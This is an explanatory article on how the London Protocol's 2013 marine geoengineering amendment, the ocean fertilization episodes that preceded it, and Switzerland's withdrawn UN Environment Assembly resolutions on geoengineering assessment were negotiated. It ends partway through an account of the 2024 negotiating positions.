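# The London Protocol geoengineering amendment and the withdrawn UN Environment Assembly resolutions as precedents for governing new technology

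## Ocean fertilization and the 2013 treaty amendment (2007–2013)

Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate or the ocean to counter climate change. Most of it is still limited to proposals and small trials, and governments have tried to address it early through United Nations bodies. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, adopted binding rules on one method, but the rules have still not taken effect. In 2019 and 2024 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, for an expert study, a much weaker measure. It withdrew its text both times because members could not agree. The UN is now working out what it can do about artificial intelligence, and these two cases offer some evidence of how such efforts turn out.

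There are two kinds of proposed methods. Carbon dioxide removal takes the gas out of the air and stores it. Solar radiation modification (SRM), also called solar geoengineering, cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight, without removing carbon dioxide. Both can use the sea. *Marine geoengineering*, a web page of the International Maritime Organization (IMO, the UN's shipping agency), lists removal methods that include sinking seaweed in deep water and adding alkaline rock so that seawater absorbs more carbon dioxide. The sunlight methods include spraying sea salt into clouds and spreading reflective foam on the surface.

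Ocean fertilization was the first geoengineering method to worry governments. It means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide. It is fairly easy to produce a bloom where the water lacks iron, but harder to keep the carbon out of the air, because small animals eat the plankton and most of the carbon soon returns to the atmosphere, as Scientific American explained in *Can Controversial Ocean Iron Fertilization Save Salmon?* Measurements of how much carbon stays in the ocean conflict. In *Nature* in October 2012, Tollefson cited an analysis of a 2004 experiment in which at least half of the carbon sank to the seabed, and other studies in which none of it stayed down.

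### The two London treaties

The London Convention dates from 1972. In 1996 its parties agreed a stricter treaty, the London Protocol, which took effect in 2006 and is meant to eventually replace the Convention. Each treaty has its own parties (the Protocol has 55), but they meet jointly, and IMO is the secretariat for both. The parties took up ocean fertilization because it involves releasing material from a ship. But the treaties regulate disposal, and someone who spreads iron to feed plankton is not trying to get rid of it. Both treaties exempt the "placement of matter for a purpose other than the mere disposal thereof", provided the placement is not contrary to the treaty's aims, and much of the legal argument since 2007 has been about that exemption.

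The parties can respond to such a problem with a resolution or an amendment. A resolution records what a meeting agreed. Governments may rely on it when they interpret the treaty, but ignoring it is not in itself a breach. An amendment changes the treaty. The parties first adopt a text at a meeting, and each government then decides whether to accept it, which means formally consenting to be bound. Under the London Protocol, once two-thirds of the parties have accepted an amendment, it enters into force for those that accepted it.

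### From Planktos to the 2010 assessment framework

In early 2007 Planktos, a San Francisco company headed by Russ George, announced that it would spread iron in the sea off the Galápagos Islands that June. It planned to sell carbon credits, which buyers use to offset their emissions. According to IMO's *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*, the United States, Greenpeace and the conservation body IUCN sent papers on the plan to the treaties' scientific advisers, who responded with a public "Statement of Concern". In November the parties endorsed the statement. They agreed that both treaties covered ocean fertilization and considered large-scale operations "currently not justified". The Planktos project never went ahead, as Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* notes, and the company went bankrupt in 2008.

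The parties adopted their first formal rule in October 2008, after what IMO describes as intensive debate. In resolution LC-LP.1(2008), they agreed that ocean fertilization other than legitimate scientific research "should not be allowed", and that governments should judge research proposals case by case. They also agreed to consider a legally binding measure the following year. By 2009 a working group was considering eight options, ranging from a further statement of concern to a new article in the Protocol. Australia and New Zealand pressed for legal certainty. The parties also considered widening the subject to marine geoengineering in general, but decided to stay with fertilization for the time being.

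In 2010 the parties were able to agree on a procedure. The 2008 resolution had made the treatment of ocean fertilization depend on whether it was "legitimate scientific research", but included no test for this. IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010)* (2010) supplied one, the Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization. Under IMO's *Assessment Framework*, a government first makes an initial assessment of the proposal, then carries out an environmental assessment that covers risk management and monitoring. In the same resolution the parties reaffirmed the limit that both treaties set on the exemption for placement. Putting matter into the sea for a purpose other than disposal should still count as dumping if it is done in a way contrary to the aims of either treaty.

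All of this remained "voluntary controls", according to *Geoengineering in the London Convention* (2013), a note by IEAGHG, a research body that takes part in the meetings.

### The biodiversity convention and the word "moratorium"

The parties to another treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, adopted decision IX/16 C in May 2008, five months before the first London resolution. They asked one another, and urged other governments, to ensure that no ocean fertilization took place until there was "an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and a global, transparent and effective mechanism to control it. They exempted small-scale research in coastal waters. In decision X/33, in 2010, they extended the approach to all climate-related geoengineering, this time inviting governments to ensure that none took place without such a mechanism. Two years later, in decision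 XI/20, they concluded that no single geoengineering approach yet met "basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability".

These decisions are not legally binding, and people have disagreed from the start about what to call them. In WikiLeaks' *cable 08LONDON3181* (2008), American diplomats wrote that the first decision was non-binding but "widely viewed as a de-facto moratorium", and reported some oceanographers' complaint that it could restrict research. Campaigners leave out "de-facto". The Hands Off Mother Earth! Alliance (2024) refers to a "global moratorium", and the ETC Group (2024) to "moratorium decisions". Tollefson wrote of a "voluntary international moratorium", which is probably the fairest short description. The parties asked governments to hold off until certain conditions are met, as in a moratorium. But they used the verbs "request", "urge" and "invite" and left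 room for research, and a state that went ahead would face political embarrassment but no legal penalty.

The parties returned to the subject in 2016 with decision XIII/14. In decision 16/22, adopted in 2024, they reaffirmed the whole series of decisions and urged governments to ensure they were implemented.

The condition in the biodiversity decisions mattered most to the London parties. It called for a control mechanism that did not exist, and from 2010 the parties described their own task in almost the same words.

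### The iron release off Haida Gwaii

In July 2012 the fishing vessel *Ocean Pearl* sailed to an eddy more than 300 kilometres west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off British Columbia, and began releasing iron into its wake. The site lay outside Canadian territorial waters. The Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, based in the village of Old Massett, ran the operation. Its chief scientist was Russ George, formerly of Planktos.

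Accounts of the amount released range from 100 to 120 tonnes of iron compounds, and the best total is about 120. The most detailed account, a notice about a scientific paper in the Scottish Government's *Marine & Fisheries News from other organisations* (2014), lists 90 tons of iron sulfate in July, 10 of iron oxide in August, and another 10 of each some days later, for a total of 100 of sulfate and 20 of oxide. The lower figures look like partial counts. The treaty parties' statement, *International concern over ocean fertilization received unanimous backing from key meeting* (2012), gave 100 tonnes and mentioned only sulfate. Scientific American reported 110, made up of 91 of sulfate and nearly 20 of oxide, which seems to leave out the last batch of sulfate. According to Tollefson, the release used five times as much iron as any earlier experiment.

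The village funded the project. In February 2011 its members voted to lend the corporation 2.5 million Canadian dollars, which the village itself borrowed and which equaled more than a fifth of its annual budget. They hoped above all to restore dwindling salmon runs, since more plankton should mean more food for young fish, but the corporation planned to repay the loan by selling carbon credits. Canada's National Research Council gave nearly 70,000 dollars and the US ocean agency NOAA provided 20 buoys, though officials at both said nobody had told them about the iron. The project did not come from the Haida Nation as a whole. WWF-Canada pointed out in *Furor over ocean fertilization* that the nation's governing council had not initiated it.

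Environment Canada, the federal environment ministry, warned the project's leaders in May 2012 that they would need a permit. NEWS1130's *Feds, Haida at odds over iron dust deposited in ocean* (2012) reported that the ministry had received no application and believed a release would break Canada's environmental protection act whether it happened inside or outside the 200-nautical-mile limit. The corporation maintained that the work was lawful research. After the release, Environment Canada opened an investigation and obtained three search warrants, which a British Columbia judge refused to set aside. The Canadian Press reported in *Company behind ocean fertilization experiment loses court bid to block charges* that ten charges were possible. The investigation was still open in April 2016, according to iPolitics in *Canada still investigating Haida Gwaii ocean fertilizing; new experiment proposed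 in Chile* (2016). Some years later, the Haida Gwaii Observer's *Divided worldviews at play in debate over ocean fertilization* reported that it had not led to charges. By then the corporation was inactive and had listed no peer-reviewed paper on the experiment.

The episode is a fair test of what the resolutions could do by themselves. They gave Canada an agreed standard to cite, but the warning and the warrants rested on Canadian law. The treaty parties met in London that autumn, expressed "grave concern" and restated the rules of 2008 and 2010.

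Australia submitted draft text for an amendment to a working group in Bonn in the first week of July 2012, and the Haida Gwaii iron release did not make the newspapers until October. The dates therefore do not support the idea that the scandal produced the 2013 amendment, though it probably made inaction harder to defend. According to IMO records, governments considered rival drafts at their meeting that autumn. Australia and South Korea wanted to regulate marine geoengineering in general, while the United States and Japan had a draft confined to ocean fertilization. The United States also put forward the option of simply gathering experience with the 2010 framework. In April 2013 Australia, Nigeria and South Korea submitted a formal proposal, and on 18 October 2013 the parties to the Protocol adopted a slightly modified version of it. The amendment is framed to cover marine geoengineering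 in general, as Australia wanted, but so far it applies only to ocean fertilization, as in the American and Japanese draft.

### What the amendment contains

IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8)* (2013) contains the amendment, which begins by adding a definition to article 1 of the Protocol. It defines marine geoengineering as "a deliberate intervention in the marine environment to manipulate natural processes" that could have harmful effects, especially widespread, long-lasting or severe ones. Countering climate change is only one possible purpose, so the definition can also cover a project to feed salmon.

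The operative rule is a new article, 6bis. Parties "shall not allow" anyone to place matter into the sea from ships, aircraft, platforms or other structures at sea for marine geoengineering activities "listed in annex 4", unless the activity's listing allows a permit. A government may issue a permit only after an assessment has found that the activity would keep pollution to a minimum, as far as practicable, and would not be contrary to the Protocol's aims.

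Annex 4 lists only ocean fertilization, which the parties defined as activity with "the principal intention of stimulating primary productivity in the oceans", meaning the growth of plankton and other organisms that live by photosynthesis. The definition excludes conventional fish farming and artificial reefs. Ocean fertilization is forbidden, except that a government may consider a permit for a project it has assessed as legitimate scientific research.

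Annex 5 governs that assessment. For research, the main requirements are these:

- The project should answer a real scientific question, with a justification of why other methods could not answer it, and it should go through peer review.
- Economic interests should not influence its design, conduct or outcome, and there should be no "financial and/or economic gain arising directly from the experiment or its outcomes". Paying contractors is acceptable, as are later earnings from patented technology.
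- The researchers must commit to publishing their results, and the money for the whole programme has to be available before work starts.
- The government must consult those concerned and identify and notify countries that the project might affect. It should seek the consent of countries with jurisdiction or interests in the region, and should consider any advice from independent international experts.
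- If there is too little information to determine the likely effects, the project goes no further.

A permit must also set conditions for monitoring and risk management. The government must report the assessment and the permit to the treaty secretariat and publish them. The 2010 framework remains the detailed test for ocean fertilization. Until the amendment enters into force, the 2008 and 2010 resolutions continue to apply to all parties.

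Under article 6bis, the restriction applies only to the activities listed in annex 4, and Columbia Law School reads it the same way. Several summaries wrongly describe it as broader. IMO states on its page that the amendment "prohibits all 'marine geoengineering' activities" except those that annex 4 lists and that qualify as legitimate research. It also calls the annex a "positive list" from which only methods "proven safe" may proceed. A Geoengineering Politics blog post from the week of adoption, *London Protocol Adopts Amendments to Regulate All Marine Geoengineering* (2013), makes the same mistake in its headline, though its text is more careful. The mistake may come from the Protocol's ordinary rule on dumping, which requires parties to prohibit the dumping of everything except the materials named in annex 1.

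Both readings lead to the same result for ocean fertilization, which may be why the error survives, but they lead to opposite results for every other method. If the list were a set of exceptions to a general ban, a method nobody had thought of in 2013 would be illegal as soon as it was invented, and listing it would relax the rules. Under the amendment as written, a new method is free of these restrictions until the parties agree to list it.

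### Three applicants

Suppose the amendment is in force and three applicants approach a government that has accepted it (only nine governments had by late 2025). Each wants to put material into the open ocean from a ship.

The first is a company that plans to spread iron and sell carbon credits for the carbon dioxide its plankton absorb. The company's principal intention is to make plankton grow, so annex 4 covers the project as ocean fertilization. It can get a permit only if it qualifies as legitimate scientific research. Even if the company hired oceanographers and called the voyage an experiment, the credits would be a financial gain arising directly from the outcome, and the government would have to refuse the permit. The Haida Gwaii project would have failed for the same reason, since its backers were counting on credits to repay the village.

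A university that proposes to use the same iron in the same eddy also needs a permit. It must show that it has a hypothesis it cannot test by other means, funding in hand, an adequate prediction of the effects, and a plan to monitor them and publish the data. Before deciding, the government notifies and consults other countries that the iron might affect. If the university meets all the requirements, the government may issue a permit with conditions but does not have to. The test applies to the project, whoever runs it, so the university would fail if it tried to cover the ship's costs by selling credits, and a company that ran the same trial with nothing to sell could pass.

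The third applicant is a company that wants to add ground alkaline rock to the sea so that the water absorbs more carbon dioxide, and to sell credits for the result. This could well count as marine geoengineering under article 1. The treaty parties stated in 2023 that adding alkalinity could cause widespread, long-lasting or severe harm. But annex 4 does not list it, so article 6bis does not apply. The amendment therefore requires no permit and no assessment under annex 5, and it does not stop the company from selling credits.

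The company is still subject to the treaty's older rules on dumping. The government would have to decide whether spreading the rock is contrary to the Protocol's aims. If it is, it should count as dumping under the 2010 resolution; if not, it falls under the exemption for placement. Each government makes that judgement for itself, so another party could decide the same case differently.

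## Why the amendment is not yet in force (2013–2026)

Article 21 of the London Protocol requires two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment, so the number of acceptances needed rises as the treaty gains members. In 2013 the Protocol had 43 parties, so 29 acceptances would have been enough. With 55 parties, it takes 37. Thailand told the 2024 meeting that it was preparing to join, and a 56th party would raise the threshold to 38. The amendment enters into force 60 days after the last necessary acceptance. If a government accepts later, the amendment takes effect for that government 60 days after it accepts, according to IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8) on the Amendment to the London Protocol* (2013).

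In August 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol*, still listed nine acceptances, the latest from May 2025. The table below also shows when the same governments accepted a 2009 amendment on exporting carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed. Like the geoengineering amendment, it needs 37 acceptances and is not in force.

| Party | Accepted the 2013 amendment | Accepted the 2009 export amendment |
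|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 24 June 2016 | November 2011 |
| Finland | 9 October 2017 | October 2017 |
| Netherlands | 3 September 2018 | November 2014 |
| Norway | 12 November 2018 | July 2011 |
| Estonia | 7 February 2019 | February 2019 |
| Germany | 5 March 2020 | Not by November 2025 |
| Australia | 28 October 2024 | October 2024 |
| Denmark | 7 May 2025 | January 2022 |
| Croatia | 13 May 2025 | By November 2025 |

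Nine acceptances in almost thirteen years is about one every 17 months. At that pace the remaining 28 would take another 40 years, until about 2066. Three governments accepted in 2024 and 2025, and at that faster rate the wait would be about 19 years. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because acceptances come irregularly, with none between March 2020 and October 2024.

### Reasons for the delay

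The reasons governments have put on record mostly concern domestic law and administrative capacity. According to the London Convention and London Protocol's *Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting* (2024), Denmark had to change its legislation before it could accept the amendment. South Africa was revising its main law on dumping and considering all four amendments made to the Protocol since 2006 together, to avoid piecemeal changes. Nigeria said some parties struggle with limited capacity and language barriers.

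The dates in the table fit this explanation. Finland, Estonia and Australia each accepted both amendments in the same month, which suggests ministries deal with treaty business in batches. Even a willing government can miss its own timetable. In 2024 Germany expected to finish its legislation on the export amendment by September 2025, but *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (Dixon, 2025) reported that it was still preparing the legislation in November 2025.

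The older London Convention has also had trouble getting amendments accepted. Only 20 of its 87 parties have accepted its 1978 amendments on settling disputes, and that number has not changed since 1996, when the parties wrote the same arrangements into the Protocol. Germany told the 2024 meeting that the low acceptance rate was a weakness of the treaty, and the parties set up a group led by Chile and Germany to look for ways to raise it.

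Other explanations are conjecture. Governments may feel little urgency because the 2008 and 2010 resolutions already give them a standard to apply, or because nobody has asked them for permission to fertilize the sea. Some may be waiting to see whether the list of regulated methods will change. Limited capacity cannot fully explain the delay. South Korea, one of the amendment's three sponsors, accepted the export amendment in 2022 but has not accepted this one. Nigeria, another sponsor, has not accepted it either, and Australia, the third, took eleven years to accept it.

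### States outside the Protocol

In October 2024 the two treaties had 101 parties between them, 46 of which belonged only to the older Convention, including the United States, Russia and Brazil. India belongs to neither treaty. The amendment would not bind any of these states if it entered into force now.

The London Convention's dumping rules bind its parties, unlike the 2008 and 2010 resolutions, but they are looser than the Protocol's. Governments must prohibit the dumping of listed materials and may issue permits for the rest. The United States signed the Protocol in 1998 but did not ratify it, and never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, so American projects depend largely on American permits. The company Vesta placed olivine sand (a ground mineral that makes seawater more alkaline) off North Carolina with an authorization under the federal water pollution statute.

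The United States is nonetheless influential in the joint meetings. An American official chaired the 2024 session, and the United States and South Africa lead the scientific working group on marine geoengineering.

### A faster route for the list

The two-thirds rule in article 21 covers changes to the body of the treaty. Changes to most of its annexes follow the much quicker procedure in article 22. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt such a change, and after 100 days it automatically takes effect for every party that has not declared itself unable to accept it for the time being.

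The parties have used this route at least twice. On 2 November 2006, with 12 votes in favour and five abstentions, they added carbon dioxide stored under the seabed to the materials that governments may permit. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* dates the change's entry into force to 10 February 2007, 100 days later. In 2022 they removed sewage sludge from the same list, and by 15 January 2023 that change was in force for every party except Canada, China and Finland, which had said they could not yet accept it.

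Annex 4, the list of regulated geoengineering methods, could be amended by the same procedure. Once 37 governments have accepted the 2013 amendment, the parties could add a method in a little over three months. This slow acceptance step has to happen only once, but until it does, annex 4 is not in force and cannot be changed this way. The parties have spent much of their time since 2022 arguing about what to do in the meantime.

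### The 2024 dispute

In 2022 the parties issued a statement on the growing interest in marine geoengineering and gave priority to four groups of methods beyond ocean fertilization: adding alkalinity to seawater, growing and sinking seaweed or other plant matter, making the sea surface more reflective with particles or tiny bubbles, and brightening marine clouds. In a second statement in 2023, summarized in IMO's *45th Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties to the London Convention*, they agreed that activities other than legitimate scientific research should be deferred.

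A legal working group also drafted a pledge under which governments that had accepted the 2013 amendment would refrain from acts defeating its purpose before it takes effect. According to the London Convention and London Protocol's *Progress report from the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering* (2023), the draft still left open whether these governments "shall" or "should" refrain.

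By 2024 the group had concluded that waiting for the amendment was not enough, because governments were already receiving requests for permits. It drafted a new resolution, published in the London Convention and London Protocol's *Progress report from the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering* (2024). The parties would have confirmed that both treaties already cover three of the four groups of methods, leaving out cloud brightening. One version of the text would have treated anything other than legitimate research as contrary to the treaties' aims, and therefore as dumping. That would have given governments a common answer to a company that wants to spread alkaline rock and sell credits. Each government now has to judge such a case for itself. But the draft's definitions were still blank, and it still contained alternative wordings in brackets, such as "should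 not be allowed" and "should be deferred".

The parties could also proceed by amendment in two ways. They could add methods to annex 4 of the pending 2013 amendment, or they could replace that amendment with a new one that repeated its text but listed more methods.

Germany supported the resolution. It considered commercial or larger-scale use of these methods unjustifiable at present and thought an agreed interpretation of the existing treaties would be "timely and of great benefit". The Netherlands also wanted to develop the resolution and saw no difficulty in amending an amendment that was not yet in force.

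The United Kingdom opposed both courses. It first wanted agreement on which methods the treaties cover and on better definitions. It warned that changing a pending text would cause confusion and might deter governments that were considering accepting it, and it preferred to wait until the 2013 amendment was in force. Finland also wanted to bring the existing text into force first. It opposed a replacement because governments that had accepted the 2013 amendment, including Finland, would have to revise their approvals.

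The United States opposed adopting a resolution until the definitions were improved. It also asked that any eventual resolution leave open the possibility of using these methods outside research. Columbia Law School also counts it among the opponents of a longer list.

The delegations disagreed about whether a resolution is binding. The United Kingdom called a resolution "a binding document" and gave this as one reason for caution. Japan held that only an amendment, not a resolution, can create new obligations. It suggested a recommendation for governments to follow voluntarily, and objected to the word "agree" because it implied a legal commitment. Japan's view is more common and matches how the parties have treated their resolutions since 2008. If the British view is widely shared, however, a resolution is not as easy an alternative to an amendment as it appears.

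The parties at the meeting settled for a statement instead of a resolution or an amendment. The London Convention and London Protocol's 2024 *Statement on Marine Geoengineering* mentions "potential benefits for mitigating climate change" as well as risks. Columbia Law School considered this a real shift, since some parties had earlier wanted to discuss only the risks.

In their 2025 *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, the parties to the London Convention and London Protocol announced a work plan to increase acceptances of the amendment. They also undertook to try again to draft a resolution and to identify options for listing new methods, and they wanted a way forward on assessment rules for 2026. They still had to agree on how to interpret the ban on financial gain from experiments, which they had adopted in 2013. By early December 2026, no account of the autumn meeting's decisions was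 widely available.

### Why provisional application has not helped

Article 6 of the Protocol prohibits the export of waste for dumping at sea, including carbon dioxide bound for storage under another country's seabed. The 2009 export amendment would lift the ban for carbon dioxide. It had 15 acceptances by November 2025, more than the 2013 amendment but also far short of the 37 needed. In 2019, on a proposal from Norway and the Netherlands, the parties agreed that willing states could apply the export amendment provisionally, before it enters into force.

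By late 2025, twelve governments had declared that they were doing so, and ten bilateral agreements were in place, many with Norway. Dixon, whose organization attends the meetings as an observer, says this arrangement made possible Northern Lights, a Norwegian storage project that is now operating.

The legal group also considered applying the 2013 amendment provisionally. The London Convention and London Protocol's *Draft background paper on provisional application of the 2013 LP amendment* (2023) preliminarily finds that international law would probably allow this. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules on treaties, lets states agree to apply a text provisionally and does not require them to reach that agreement when they adopt the text.

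Japan argued in the draft that the 2013 amendment did not need provisional application. Provisional application was essential for the 2009 amendment because a country that exported carbon dioxide before that amendment took effect would otherwise break the existing treaty. The 2013 amendment adds restrictions instead of removing one, so any government can already impose them through its own law without breaking the treaty.

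Canada accepted the legal point but saw some advantages in provisional application. It would make the rules binding on the states that chose it and would encourage them to start issuing permits under the new system. But governments might regard it as sufficient and never accept the amendment, which would delay entry into force even more. The group did not reach a consensus.

Japan's argument is legally sound, but it assumes that governments will act early. Australia has accepted the amendment, but its new legislation will not take effect until the amendment does. The more important difference between the two amendments is probably what governments gain by applying them early. Two countries can agree between themselves to apply the export rules provisionally, which gives Norway customers for its storage sites and its partners somewhere to send their carbon dioxide. A government that applies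 the fertilization rules early gets no comparable benefit. It restricts its own companies, while a project it rejects may be able to proceed under another country's flag.

### Ocean fertilization after the resolutions

The non-binding resolutions have had some effect, although it is hard to separate from the effects of other causes. Planktos abandoned its plans before the parties had adopted any formal rule, so the 2008 resolution was not the cause. In early 2009 German and Indian scientists released iron in the Southern Ocean in the LOHAFEX experiment, but only after the German research ministry had briefly halted it for an environmental review. The Haida Gwaii project went ahead in 2012 despite both resolutions.

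The fertilization proposal that the United States reported to the 2024 meeting came from Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions, an international consortium of researchers. The parties wanted roughly this change, from selling credits to doing science. Doubts about how much carbon stays in the sea must also have discouraged investors.

Some advocates still hope the London Protocol will allow more than research. In November 2026, Climate Emergency Forum's *Climate Restoration* (2026) announced a press conference on an ocean study planned for 2027 and on a proposed pathway under the Protocol for carbon removal "beyond research".

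Governments' use of the texts provides better evidence. A Canadian institute that wanted an experimental area for adding alkalinity sent the authorities a draft outline of an assessment based on annex 5 of the 2013 amendment, although that annex is not in force and adding alkalinity is not on the amendment's list. Germany has put the amendment's approach into national law and in 2024 was preparing to extend it to other methods.

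### The growth of marine carbon removal

Commercial interest has moved to methods that the amendment does not list. In 2024, Planetary Technologies was in the second year of a three-year pilot adding an alkaline hydroxide to the water in Halifax Harbour, Canada. In the United States, several groups had sent the authorities preliminary plans to sink land-grown plant matter at sea. In 2023, the company Seafields, working with another company, Running Tide, and a German research institute, put bales of seaweed into Norwegian waters from a German research ship. Norway appeared to have authorized this, but the German authorities were still considering whether it had been lawful under German rules. Canada told the 2024 meeting that, according to media reports, Running Tide was closing down.

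Dixon reported that, by 2025, the number of private projects worried many of the governments and campaign groups at the meeting. Many of the companies hoped to sell carbon credits, and they did not necessarily have permits or share their data.

A longer list would not cover all of these projects. The Halifax pilot releases its hydroxide through an outfall on land, so Canada's law on disposal at sea does not apply to it. The 2013 amendment has the same gap because it covers only releases from craft or structures at sea. In its 2023 analysis, the legal group said that discharge through a pipeline would not meet this condition, but it left open whether the fitting at the end of the pipe might count as a structure at sea. A company could therefore avoid the permit rules by moving its operation to the shore.

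Pressure to settle the rules also comes from outside the treaty meetings. Webb (2026) wrote in September, in *New National Academies of Sciences’ Report on Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal*, that a new report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, highlighted the need for governance reforms.

Some researchers and their supporters think regulation is coming too soon. Before the 2024 meeting, Ocean Visions, a network of non-governmental organizations, published a statement urging the parties to reject the draft resolution and make no further regulatory decisions on marine carbon removal. It worried that the rules would burden research that was only beginning to grow. The first version of the statement gave the impression that more than 400 scientists had signed it. Several German and Canadian scientists on the list then said publicly that they had not signed, and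 Ocean Visions revised the statement. Some delegations also rejected its argument, replying that they were trying to build a system that protected the sea and still allowed legitimate research.

The objection is partly valid for research that depends on private money. The draft resolution would have required projects to pass the annex 5 test, including its ban on financial gain. The United States said in its national research strategy of November 2024 that private funding plays "a key role" in the field, and noted that companies raise it partly on promises from investors to buy credits later. Those companies would have to change how they pay for their trials.

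In Germany, on the other hand, a longer list would make research easier. In 2024, German law allowed experiments in ocean fertilization, which is listed, and prohibited research on every other kind of marine geoengineering. The government's plan to add selected methods to its own list would let scientists apply for permission to research them.

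## The withdrawn UN Environment Assembly resolutions (2019 and 2024)

While the London amendment still lacked the acceptances it needed to enter into force, Switzerland proposed a much smaller step at the UN Environment Assembly (UNEA). In two draft resolutions, it asked for an assessment of geoengineering technologies, not for their regulation.

### How the assembly decides

The UN Environment Assembly (UNEA) governs the Nairobi-based UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The UN General Assembly created UNEA in 2012 and 2013 by opening UNEP's 58-member council to every member state and renaming it (Zaman, Dubrova and colleagues, 2024, *Summary of the Sixth Session of the Open-ended Committee of Permanent Representatives*). UNEA meets about every two years. Its resolutions do not bind governments and mostly consist of appeals to members and instructions to UNEP, for example to write a report or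 convene experts.

Any member can submit a draft. Delegates propose changes, with disputed words in square brackets, and the sponsor or the chairs then issue shorter versions in the hope that nobody will object. The researchers McLaren and Corry, who observed the negotiations in both years, point out in *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN* that this practice lets any country, especially a powerful one, block a whole resolution.

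*UNEA-6 Highlights* (Zaman, Dubrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that in February 2024 Ukraine asked what would happen if delegates could not reach consensus, and UNEP's legal adviser replied that they would have to vote, by show of hands or roll call. In practice, sponsors tend to withdraw a draft that is still in serious dispute. The assembly adopted 15 resolutions at that session. The Swiss draft on geoengineering was one of four that sponsors withdrew after long negotiations, along with drafts on climate justice, nature-based solutions and the circular economy.

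### 2019: from a study to a compilation

The first Swiss draft covered both carbon dioxide removal and SRM. Switzerland wanted UNEP, advised by an independent panel, to report on the state of the science, who was active in the field, the possible effects, and how governments controlled or could control the technologies. According to the Swiss concept note in C2G2's *Preparing for UNEA-4* (2019), the purpose was to understand the implications and prevent any country from acting alone. The note expressly ruled out promoting the technologies.

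Sources differ on the number of co-sponsors. Scientific American's *U.S. Blocks U.N. Resolution on Geoengineering* (2019) and Chatterjee's *Solar Radiation Modification resolution withdrawn at UNEA-6* (2024) each list ten. Both include Burkina Faso, Georgia, Liechtenstein, Mali, Mexico, Micronesia, Montenegro, Niger and Senegal, but one adds New Zealand and the other South Korea. Together the lists name eleven countries, which matches the count in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Civil society reiterates call for a ban on geoengineering* (2019), so there were probably at least eleven co-sponsors.

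The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition, and Scientific American reported that Brazil joined them. The Americans wanted to leave the subject to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, and refused to accept any other study before its next major report, due in 2021 and 2022. Opponents also called a study premature and said the technologies were too different to assess together. Saudi Arabia feared that treating carbon removal alongside SRM would lead governments to restrict removal unduly.

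The argument for the IPCC had some merit, since its mandate includes possible responses to climate change, as Legal Planet's *Governing Geoengineering at the United Nations* noted. But the IPCC mainly assesses science and does not propose regulation, and Switzerland wanted both science and regulation covered by August 2020. American and Saudi support for the panel was also surprising, because three months earlier the two countries had joined Russia in refusing to "welcome" its report on 1.5 degrees of warming.

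Switzerland made repeated concessions, which Corry described in *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution* (Corry, Möller and colleagues), a collection of short essays by nine experts. The drafters deleted a line on the lack of multilateral control and named the IPCC as the "main" and later the "primary" forum for assessment. They added a warning against duplicating work and acknowledged that the technologies differed widely. They also reduced the study to a compilation of existing research and a list of the UN bodies that had already passed resolutions on geoengineering. Opponents then put the whole text in brackets, marking it as not agreed, and Switzerland withdrew it on 13 March 2019.

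Observers disagree about who blocked the final version. McLaren wrote that the United States and Saudi Arabia rejected every compromise. Matthias Honegger, another researcher who was there, thought the Americans were ready to accept a last, much shorter text. In his account, the European Union refused it because Switzerland had removed a reference to the precautionary principle (the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before the science is certain). Scientific American reported that the final text still contained the principle and that no European country opposed it. Several versions circulated in the last days, and these accounts may describe different ones. American and Saudi opposition to the original draft is well documented, but it is uncertain whether a more flexible EU could have saved a weaker one.

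### 2024: from an expert group to a list of options

Switzerland submitted another draft in 2024, this time on SRM alone, proposing a scientific expert group supported by UNEP. The group would have considered the state of the science, who was developing the technologies, their risks and benefits, and ethical questions such as whether the prospect of SRM would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Senegal and Guinea withdrew their support during the preparatory week, according to Chatterjee, leaving Switzerland and Monaco as the proponents, with Georgia and Israel as co-sponsors.

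Many more governments took part than in 2019, and the African Group, led by Djibouti, set much of the agenda. In August 2023, Africa's environment ministers had called for a global mechanism for the "non-use" of SRM, close to the non-use agreement a group of academics had proposed in 2022. Djibouti told delegates that the technology posed "severe and maybe even existential risks" and asked that the resolution recognize the ministers' call. The main positions were as follows.

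| Issue | African Group | European Union | United States and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use | Recognize the 2023 call | Have experts examine restrictions or bans on deployment | No mention of non-use or moratoriums |
| What to study | Risks, including social, legal and security questions | Mainly risks, plus ethics, human rights and regulation | Natural science, covering benefits as well as risks |
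| Who should lead | UNEP, with regional balance | UNEP, working with other bodies | Existing scientific bodies outside UNEP |
| Precaution | Include the principle | Include the principle | US accepted a "precautionary approach"; Saudi Arabia opposed the principle |

The United States proposed that the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates climate research and is linked to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), do the work. It later said it could accept UNEP working with the programme. Japan took a similar position. India also wanted to limit the work to science, but suggested that any expert group report to the scientific body of the UN climate convention.

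Colombia, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Vanuatu broadly supported the African Group. Mexico had co-sponsored the 2019 draft, but since then an American company, Make Sunsets, had launched balloons in Mexico for SRM experiments without permission, which Mexico called a violation of its sovereignty. Brazil, which had helped block the 2019 draft, now supported a reference to non-use. Pakistan wanted the text to call the risks "unacceptable" instead of "potential" throughout.

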